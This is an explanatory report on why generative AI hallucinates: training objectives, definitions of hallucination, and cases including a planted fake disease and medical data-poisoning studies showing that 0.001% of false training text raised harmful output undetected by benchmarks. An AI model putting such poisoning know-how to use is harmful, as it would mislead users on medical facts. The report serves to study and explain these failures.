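# Hallucination in generative AI: how training data lead to false outputs in text and in scientific prediction

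## How generative models learn from data

Generative artificial intelligence systems produce new text, images, sound or scientific structures after training on large collections of examples. They include chatbots, image generators and some of the systems that predict the shapes of proteins or next week's weather. All of them sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible outputs, presented as fact, that are false or unsupported. A hallucination can occur because the model misinterpreted its training data, which is a common explanation, but also because the data already contained the falsehood or contained nothing on the point. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what a model learns from its data.

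### Labels and whole outputs

A classifier assigns a label to its input, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray, while a generative model produces the whole X-ray. In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, the philosopher Rathkopf (2025) defines generative AI as machine learning that produces complex data structures which follow the patterns in the training data but go beyond its exact examples. By "complex" he means that the output has a great many parts. A 12-megapixel photograph, by his figures, has about 10 to the power of 86,000,000 possible versions, and a protein chain of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, has about 10 to the power of 130 possible sequences. No training set covers more than a tiny fraction of these possibilities, so the model has to fill in the rest.

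A generative model learns probabilities from its training data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the training examples as samples from an unknown distribution, in which some words, shapes and combinations appear often and others seldom or never. This report calls it the training distribution. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's own distribution is as close as possible to the training distribution. The model then generates an output by drawing a sample from its own distribution.

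This goal does not take truth into account, so it rewards the model equally for assigning probability to a true sentence and to a false one that appears equally often in the data. The goal is also incomplete. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) points out that rewarding a model for the data it has seen does not determine what it should do with data it has never seen, and that a model that merely copied its training set would, in a narrow sense, have solved the problem.

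### Predicting the next word

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the unfinished sentence "The river that flows through Braunschweig is the", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The correct river is the Oker; Braunschweig is a city in northern Germany. The probabilities in the table below are invented and treat each river's name as a single token. The last column gives the penalty, explained later, that the model would incur in training if the text continued with that word.

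| Next word | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Oker | 50% | 0.69 |
| Oder | 20% | 1.61 |
| Weser | 15% | 1.90 |
| Oste | 5% | 3.00 |
| all other words together | 10% | – |

The software then picks one word, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next word. With the numbers in the table, one answer in five would name the Oder, which runs along the Polish border. That sentence would sound as certain as the correct one, because the text doesn't show the 20% probability.

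Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, asked a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3 the Braunschweig question. They varied a setting that discards improbable tokens before one is drawn at random. With no cut-off, the model answered "Ocker", which is not a river. When they discarded every token with a probability below 6%, it answered the Oste, a real river in the region. At 15%, it answered the Oder, then added that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. These are single answers from one small model, so they prove little about the setting, but they suggest that random sampling was not the only cause of the error, since stricter cut-offs never produced the right name.

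During training there is no draw. The model receives real text, assigns probabilities to each next token, and incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is the cross-entropy loss. In words, it is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over the text:

L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given all the earlier tokens. A probability of 100% adds nothing to the loss, and the loss rises steeply as the probability falls towards zero. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

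Suppose ten documents in the training data complete the Braunschweig sentence, nine with "Oker" and one, by mistake, with "Oder". A model that gives "Oker" 90% and "Oder" 10% has an average loss of 0.33 on that word. A model that gives "Oker" 99% and "Oder" 1% is closer to the truth, but its average loss is higher, at 0.47, so training favours the first model. The loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something in the data. This is why, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains, this kind of training spreads probability over everything in the data, including mistakes.

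The formula also scores only text that is in the data, and the data don't mark false sentences as false. Giving probability to a falsehood nobody wrote down worsens the model's score only indirectly, by leaving less probability for real text.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to answers match how often such answers are right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this with a weather forecaster, borrowing the example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage she uses. A calibrated forecaster may still be of little use, such as one who announces a 30% chance every morning in a town where it rains on three days in ten.

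Cross-entropy pushes models towards calibration, even though calibration is not an explicit goal of training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, giving its top answers less probability would lower its loss, and they argue that long training should make such an easy improvement. They then tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They put each question to a model many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict the next word were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they first reasoned step by step.

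So a language model's probabilities carry information about its chances of being right, but they are calibrated to its training data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) derives the same result, provided that the training data represent the task well. The model that gives the Oder 10% matches its ten documents perfectly, even though the river is always the Oker.

### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model continues the text it is given. If given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, as might happen on a web page.

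Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Companies seldom publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its Olmo 3 models, along with the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by two much shorter stages on selected material. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days. In post-training, the model first learned to imitate example answers, using the same next-token loss as before. It then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which shifted it towards the better ones. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the score by checking the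 result.

The last two steps train the model to earn approval or a score rather than to resemble a body of text. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training makes models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it also tends to worsen calibration. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where confidence matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely after it. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern across the assistants they tested.

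### Diffusion models

Images, proteins and weather maps have no natural starting point, so many developers generate them with a diffusion model, which works on the whole output at once. The process has four steps, two in training and two in use.

1. Add noise. The training software takes a real example, say a photograph of a church, and mixes in random noise until only static is left. The noise follows a fixed schedule, and as *Diffusion Models* (2025) shows, a formula gives the picture at any stage of decay directly from the original.
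2. Learn to remove it. The network receives a noisy picture and estimates what change would make it more like the training data. Since the software added the noise itself, it can grade every attempt without human help.
3. Start from noise. To make a new picture, the software generates fresh static.
4. Denoise. The network cleans the static a little at a time. Broad shapes emerge first and detail later.

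In training, the noise covered an image of a church, but in use the model starts with only noise, so every window and roof tile comes from learned patterns, steered by any instructions the user supplies. Pham shows how the amount of training data affects the output, using diffusion models trained on points from a circle. With two training points, the model reproduced those two. With about nine, it began to produce points that matched none of the data. With 1,000, its output covered the whole circle, including stretches where no training point lay. Filling in those gaps gave a correct result here, but the same process produces errors when the data suggest the wrong shape.

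Scientific systems also generate outputs by denoising, but they use different inputs. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of proteins and other molecules, starts from the list of a protein's amino acids. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a weather model, also from Google DeepMind, that starts from the two most recent states of the atmosphere. The model turns noise into a forecast of the global weather 12 hours later, then feeds that forecast back in, reaching 15 days ahead after 30 rounds. Different noise produces a different forecast, so forecasters can run the model many times and see how much the results vary. Each run still produces a complete map, and plain denoising has no equivalent of a language model's ability to answer "I don't know".

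### What the models learn from

Language models learn mostly from the web, and the usual starting point is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) describes it as the largest open source of its kind and the base of the web text behind GPT, Llama and other model families. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, adult content, repetition, unusual length and languages other than English removed 84.6% of them, and deleting duplicates cut the remainder to 9.7 billion. A program trained on chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text then graded the remaining documents for quality, which is a test of style. None of these steps checks whether a claim is true, and a false claim that is well written passes them more easily than a true one that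 is badly written. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of the final pretraining mix.

AlphaFold learns mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have determined by experiment, often over months of work on a single protein. Outright falsehoods are much rarer there than on the web, but the archive covers only what laboratories have managed to measure.

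Price and colleagues trained GenCast on 40 years of ERA5 data, from 1979 to 2018. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather that combines historical observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. It has a value for every point on the globe, including stretches of ocean where nobody was measuring, so some of the training data are estimates. Its quality also varies, and the team had so little confidence in its rainfall figures that they left precipitation out of their main results.

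### Four ways to a false output

Training data may contain false statements. If enough web pages wrongly place Braunschweig on the Oder, a model that has learned its data perfectly will repeat the error. This inherited error counts as a success under the cross-entropy loss.

A model can also learn the wrong pattern from training data that are true and contain everything needed for a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got answers of two and three. The error did not come from a web page with the wrong spelling. Part of the difficulty is that such models receive words in chunks, for instance D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter.

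Training data contain little or no information on many questions. An obscure person's birthday may appear on one page or on none, and it can't be inferred from patterns in other people's birthdays. Filtering cannot supply the missing information because, as Paris et al. observe, no later step can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. The model still assigns a probability to every date in the year, and sampling from those probabilities produces a fabrication, a false statement that no training document contains.

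Finally, training may reward guessing. This happens mainly in post-training and in the tests developers use to compare models. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model with a one-in-twenty chance of being right still scores higher on average by answering than by not answering.

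## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about which outputs to call hallucinations. Some include every plausible falsehood, others exclude errors that came from the data, and others include true statements that lack support. The word at first described something useful, and its meaning has changed several times since the 1980s.

### From added detail to false answers

An early use of the term "hallucination" is in the title of Mjolsness's doctoral thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (1986), but Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace it to later work on photographs of faces. Baker and Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, described a program that learns how light and dark usually vary across a face seen from the front. From as few as two or three low-resolution images, it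 could produce a picture with 16 to 64 times as many pixels. The extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated", meaning they suited a typical face but no camera had recorded them. The program's intended uses, according to their conference paper of the same title (2000), included recognising tiny faces in surveillance footage, where an invented detail could matter.

Protein designers still use "hallucination" for a deliberate method. They start with a random string of amino acids and keep changing it until a structure-prediction network predicts a well-defined shape. They then make the protein in a laboratory to see whether it folds that way.

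The negative sense spread in the late 2010s, when researchers noticed that neural translation programs sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) defines hallucinations as translations containing content detached from the source text. Some occur only after a trivial change to the input, such as a misspelling or altered capitalization, while others occur with ordinary text. Researchers also applied the word to image-captioning programs that mentioned objects missing from the picture.

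After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began to use "hallucination" for almost any false answer from a chatbot. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases and found 333 publications that defined the term. Hardly any of these were published outside computer science before ChatGPT. The definitions varied, and some contradicted each other.

### Falsehood, lack of support, or the model's own error

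Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, whatever their source. They divide the set of all plausible texts, X, into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one plausible falsehood. Gibberish falls outside X, and "I don't know" belongs to V. A biography with one wrong date therefore counts as an error, as does one that is wrong throughout, although they remark that it would be natural to consider degrees of error.

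An older definition compares the output with a text that the user supplies, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. Ji and colleagues call content hallucinated if it is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They treat agreement with facts about the world as a separate property, called factuality. So if a model recites a real person's phone number from its training data, they count it as a hallucination, because the number isn't in the source.

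In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) tested how much this distinction matters. They gave trained annotators 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four written by machines and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained material that the article did not support. Most of this material was new information, and over 90% of the new information was wrong, so unsupported material from these systems was likely to be false.

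But some additions were true. A summary from another system correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, although the article didn't mention the year and the summary misnamed the candidate Zac Goldsmith as "Zac Goldwin". Maynez and colleagues call a true addition like this date a "factual hallucination" and consider it acceptable if it improves the summary. Among the systems they tested, those with pretraining had the highest share of true additions, so the two standards probably give different results more often now that models have learned more.

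Because many questions to chatbots come without any source text, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats the training data as a source too. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the prompt. In one example, a model's training data end in September 2023. If, after the 2024 Games in Paris, the model names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination, since it agrees with the training data. In another example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the Games were in Paris.

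Bang and colleagues made this choice for practical reasons. Facts about the world may be hard to establish or controversial, and hallucinations and factual errors have different remedies. Training a model to decline uncertain questions reduces hallucination in their sense but gives it no new facts, while a search tool can supply missing ones. Kalai and colleagues avoid the choice by assuming that the training data contain no errors. A false statement then can't have support in the data, so their result about minimum error rates holds under both definitions. In practice the definitions still differ, because web text contains many errors and even error-free data would leave some true statements without support.

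As a first approximation, Rathkopf describes hallucinations as errors that the model in some sense produces itself rather than merely inheriting them from its training data. By this definition, a chatbot hallucinates when it invents a birthday but not when it repeats a popular myth. He admits that this is vague. For example, a model that combines parts of two true sentences into a false one makes the error itself, even though all its material comes from the data. For scientific work, he later defines a narrower class, "corrosive hallucinations", which change conclusions and which nobody can anticipate.

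Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that the existing definitions mostly differ in what they compare the output with. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a specialist in general questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want testers to name their reference "world", such as a document, a database or the facts at large, and to state which source takes priority in a conflict. An output y, given in response to an input x, is then a hallucination if

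T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y

T marks each claim as true, false or unknown according to the chosen world and priority rule. Unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. This seems to conflict with the older definition, under which any unsupported claim is a hallucination, but a tester can remove the conflict by declaring the source document complete, so that anything it omits is false. The scheme makes assumptions explicit but doesn't provide a way to choose the world.

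### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Most of this literature also divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Ji and colleagues illustrate the division with a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday." The translation "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is an extrinsic one, because the source doesn't mention a friend or Michael's mood but doesn't rule them out either.

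Later researchers kept the two words and changed what they mean.

| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | misrepresents information in the document | adds information that nobody could infer from the document |
| Ji and colleagues | contradicts the source | the source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Bang and colleagues | contradicts the prompt or lacks support in it | is inconsistent with the training data, and the prompt cannot settle the matter |
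| Kalai and colleagues | contradicts the prompt | contradicts the training data or external reality |

Michael's invented friend is an extrinsic hallucination under the definition in the second row, but could be intrinsic under the third, which only requires that the prompt not support the claim. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from two studies may therefore measure different things.

The choice of definition also affects tools for detecting hallucinations. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty on three small, older language models. In one task, a response counted as hallucinated if human annotators had marked any passage that the supplied text contradicted or did not support, even if the passage was true. In another, the model failed if it accepted a question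 about something that does not exist. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and the ranking of the 46 methods changed considerably from task to task. The tasks also differed in other ways, so these results can't be attributed to the definitions alone. Still, a detector that works for one kind of hallucination may well miss another.

### Objections to the word

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a perception without an external stimulus. Maleki and colleagues report that the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard objects to using the term for AI errors. He argues that AI models have no sensory perception, and that their errors arise from data and prompts, not from the absence of a stimulus. He also considers the metaphor stigmatising because it links a fault in a machine with a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia.

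Ji and colleagues defend the analogy by arguing that a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and that hallucinated text likewise seems fluent and well grounded, so readers find it hard to spot. This is true, but a person who hallucinates has the false perception themselves, whereas a model produces text that may deceive its reader. The defence also leaves the objection about stigma unanswered.

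Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the medical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive. It describes the made-up birthday better than "hallucination" does, because the error involves missing information rather than perception. But it is a poor name for a myth that the model learned from thousands of web pages, because there is no gap to fill. Maleki and colleagues point out that "confabulation" too has connections to mental health conditions. They suggest "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" (repeating training data or its patterns without understanding) and "hasty generalization" instead, each of which fits only some errors.

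The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that the right word is "bullshit", not "hallucination". They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished a liar, who tries to hide the truth, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. On their account, a language model is indifferent to truth, so it is an accident whether any of its statements is true or false. Pretraining supports this view to some extent, since it rewards a model for matching text whether or not the text is true.

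This proposal has two problems. If indifference to truth makes an output bullshit, the correct answer about Braunschweig's river is bullshit too, and we still need another word for the wrong one. "By accident" is also too strong. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models give well-calibrated probabilities to short answers. Later training on mathematics and programming rewards answers that a program has checked, which can teach a model to be right more often, whether or not it cares about anything.

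The argument does draw attention to the lack of intent. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, also stresses that AI systems produce falsehoods without beliefs or any aim to deceive, which makes them hard to fit into theories of misinformation that start from human motives. Rathkopf agrees that "hallucination" invites a misleading comparison with human perception, but keeps the term because it is already widespread and a new one would make a difficult discussion harder. That seems reasonable as long as nobody infers the cause of an error from its name.

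### Testing the definitions on hard cases

The table below applies the three main definitions to cases where they give different results. "Yes" means that the output counts as a hallucination.

| Case | Plausible falsehood | No support in data or prompt | Model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot repeats a myth found in its data | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot guesses a birthday correctly | No | Yes | No |
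| Someone takes a generated cat picture for a portrait of a real cat | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Someone takes the same picture as an example of how cats look | No | Unclear | No |
| A model proposes a new protein shape, which proves real | No | Yes, if read strictly | No |

A chatbot that repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains misleads its user just as much as one that makes up a new falsehood about the brain. Bang and colleagues, however, do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. With billions of web pages in the training data, their definition would exclude almost any popular falsehood. The first definition gives the sensible result here. Rathkopf's distinction is still useful for finding a remedy, because better data could prevent an inherited error but may do nothing about a fabrication.

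The birthday example is harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If a fourth attempt had happened to give the right date, that answer would not be a plausible falsehood or any other kind of error, but it would deserve no more trust than the other three. It would count as a hallucination only under the second definition.

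A definition that judges outputs against training data is difficult to apply because companies seldom publish that data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Their short-answer test compares each answer with a reference answer drawn from a Wikipedia page, so a lucky guess would pass, as it would in an ordinary test of factual accuracy. It is clearer to call such a guess true but unsupported, and to measure how often unsupported guesses are wrong.

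Rathkopf describes a website of realistic cat pictures made by a neural network. A picture is a hallucination if a visitor takes it for a photograph of a particular cat, because that cat does not exist, but it is accurate if the visitor only wants to know what cats look like. Comparing the picture with the training data can't separate the two cases, because both are the same in each case. Depending on what "support" means, either every new cat picture lacks it or every realistic one has it. The other two definitions work only after someone has stated what the picture is supposed to show.

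The protein raises the opposite worry, that a definition might classify a correct output as a hallucination. Rathkopf argues that if departing from the training data were enough to make an output a hallucination, every discovery would be one. The same goes for definitions that count any output to which the model gives a low probability. Bang and colleagues designed their definition for text, but read leniently, it could treat the new shape as consistent with the general patterns in the data. However, an equally novel shape that turned out to be wrong might also be consistent with those patterns. Only an experiment can distinguish the two, and until one is done, the output should be labelled "unknown".

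Falsity therefore has to be judged against the world, even when the task is to summarise a document, because a summary makes a claim about what the document contains, and the document is part of the world. In the Mars example, the user asked about the document, so "Paris" is false, although it would be true as an answer about the Olympics. Support is a separate question that concerns the information the model had, so a well-supported statement can be false and an unsupported one can be true.

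### How much "misinterpreted data" explains

Most of these cases do not fit the common explanation that a model misinterpreted its training data. The chatbot that repeats the brain myth may have learned its data accurately, and the one that guesses a birthday may have had no data on the subject. In the cat example, the visitor misinterprets the picture.

Some errors do fit, such as one Shao recounts from February 2025. Google's AI Overview, which places AI-written answers above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system had a source but failed to treat it as satire. Even here, it may have misread a page found during the search rather than anything in its training data. The "Zac Goldwin" error is similar, since the article gave the candidate's name correctly and the model still got it wrong.

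## When the training data are false or misread

A false answer may repeat a falsehood in the training data or come from a misreading of accurate documents. To tell which has happened, researchers have to find the documents the model learned from. With commercial models, they can usually only infer which documents those were, as they did when a nonsensical phrase began to appear in scientific papers.

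### Vegetative electron microscopy

The "vegetative electron microscope" does not exist, but early in 2025 Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn research, counted nearly two dozen papers that mentioned one. A Russian chemist had spotted the phrase in 2022 and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers. Magazinov suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. On one page, the word "vegetative", from a sentence about cell walls, is directly beside "electron microscopy" in the next column. Software that read straight across the two columns would join them into one phrase.

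*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two scanned papers from the 1950s, and then to Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 that used it in English captions and abstracts. A translation error probably explains the Iranian papers better than the scan does. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, as readers of Retraction Watch's article had also pointed out. This would explain why many of the papers that use the phrase have Iranian authors. Nobody has proved either origin, and both errors may have put the phrase on the web.

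Magazinov also speculated that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the scan and passed it on to the papers' authors. That may be true of some later papers, but OpenAI released GPT-3, the earliest model known to produce the phrase, only in 2020.

Not all publishers treated the phrase as an error. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases among other problems. Elsevier at first defended another paper, about cellulose made by bacteria, because the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

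Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced it.

The researchers then compared what they knew about each model's training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. GPT-3 was trained on it, whereas GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, and BERT on Wikipedia and books. The comparison isn't conclusive, because GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and could memorise more rare phrases. The prompts also came from the papers themselves, so the test shows that the models had stored the phrase, but not how often an ordinary user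 would see it.

If the error began with the scan, the scanning software misread the page. The two words were already side by side in the text by the time a language model trained on it, so the model learned the text correctly and inherited the error.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's Gothenburg University, planted a made-up condition called bixonimania online. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and pinkish eyelids, brought on by blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention of a condition into a full-blown disease. *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026.

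According to the newsletter aicentral, the team published two blog posts in March 2024, followed by two preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They filled the preprints with signs of a hoax. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, has a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". Its methods section describes "fifty made-up individuals", and its funders include a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. Readers need a little knowledge to notice some of the other signs. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and the results mention skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI.

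Chatbots presented the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on the *Nature* report. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström listed symptoms alone, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled these out and said she spent a lot of time in front of screens.

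The hoax also fooled some scientists. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. Before the retraction, anyone who checked the chatbots' answers against the medical literature could have found a journal article that described bixonimania as an emerging condition.

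### Training or live search

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment expecting the invented disease to enter language models through Common Crawl, a source of training data, if at all. But many chatbots also search the web while answering, and the pages they find become part of the prompt.

The dates suggest that the April answers came from search rather than training. The preprint of 6 May appeared too late to have caused them, and the blog posts were at most about two months old. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took roughly eight weeks, not counting the time spent collecting and filtering the data, and companies usually test a model before they release it. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine Bing and could have found a blog post within days. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbots picked up the posts "immediately", which also fits search better than training.

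Later answers are harder to explain, because newer models may have trained on web pages collected after the hoax began. The wording of an answer alone does not show whether it came from training data or a web search. A researcher could find out by asking the same model with web access switched off, or by using a model such as Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can search.

False text that a chatbot finds by searching the web needs a different repair from false text it was trained on. On 10 April 2026 the preprint server withdrew the paper by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) and put a notice about fabricated content in its place. A chatbot that searches the web can now find the notice, but a model that trained on an older copy of the page won't reflect it unless its developer trains it again.

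By either route, the chatbots could have picked up the error from the blog posts, which described the disease as real. If they took it from the preprints, that would be closer to misreading, because the preprints describe their participants as made up. Next-word training gives that description little weight, since "made-up" appears only a few times among hundreds of words in the style of a medical paper. A model can therefore predict the text well without learning that the paper is a joke.

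### How much false text it takes

The hoax shows that a few pages can be enough to mislead a chatbot with search, but it can't show how much false text in the training data it takes to mislead a model. Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University measured this in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by training their own models on data that contained a known amount of misinformation.

The researchers started with the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the documents in the Pile mentioned at least one of these topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with them. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content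 on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted.

Alber and colleagues then tested a smaller amount of misinformation. In a passage that Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, they report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate, and increased harmful content by 4.8% relative to a model trained on the unaltered data.

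The figure of 0.001% makes the dose look smaller than it was, because most of the other text had nothing to do with vaccines. If 60 topics account for 4.5% of documents, an average topic accounts for about 0.075%, so false text equal to 0.001% of all the text would be more than 1% of the text on that topic. This is a rough estimate, and vaccines are probably a more popular topic than most, but it helps explain the result, since models reproduce the frequencies in their data.

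The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the damage. Changing the prompts and training the models further on instructions did not repair it. The team had more success with a program that picked out medical phrases in the output and compared them with a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the program caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

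False text can also displace facts that a model has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, further trained existing models on mixtures of true and false versions of the same facts. When at least half of the mixture was false, more than 55% of responses switched from the correct version to the false one. Overall performance again showed little sign of decline.

An experiment with social media posts comes closest to separating inherited errors from misreading. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained copies of one model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral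 text. They then asked three copies of each kind 12 questions about the fires, and counted how many of the 36 answers from each kind included the claim that people had been arrested for arson.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 false answers came from the ten questions, out of 12, that did not mention arson. Misreading seems to have been rare, since models trained on the corrected posts seldom made the claim, and the difference between three false answers and one could be chance. After false training, the number of false answers also varied a lot between copies, from two in 12 to eight.

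The models often omitted the number 183 from the posts but repeated the story about arrests. In another version of the experiment, Tian and Rizoiu kept the misleading wording but gave the correct figure of 24, and the models still generated claims of arson arrests. Checking only the numbers in the training data would have missed the misleading wording.

### Popular misconceptions

Most falsehoods on the web are there because people believe them. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the popular wrong answer is arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of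 the same family, which suggested that models that imitate web text more closely also repeat more of its myths. The researchers had dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which biased the test against that model, but they saw the same trend in other families.

The trend no longer holds for the assistants people use. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test after pretraining, but much better after post-training. Assistants can learn to avoid repeating a well-known myth even though it remains in their pretraining data.

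TruthfulQA has also become a poor test. Its questions and answers have been online for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option in 79.6% of the original multiple-choice items without seeing the question, and its creators released a revised version. The test also covers only misconceptions that somebody thought to include, so even a perfect score would not rule out others. Nobody would have written a question about vegetative electron microscopy before 2022.

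### Why filtering is hard

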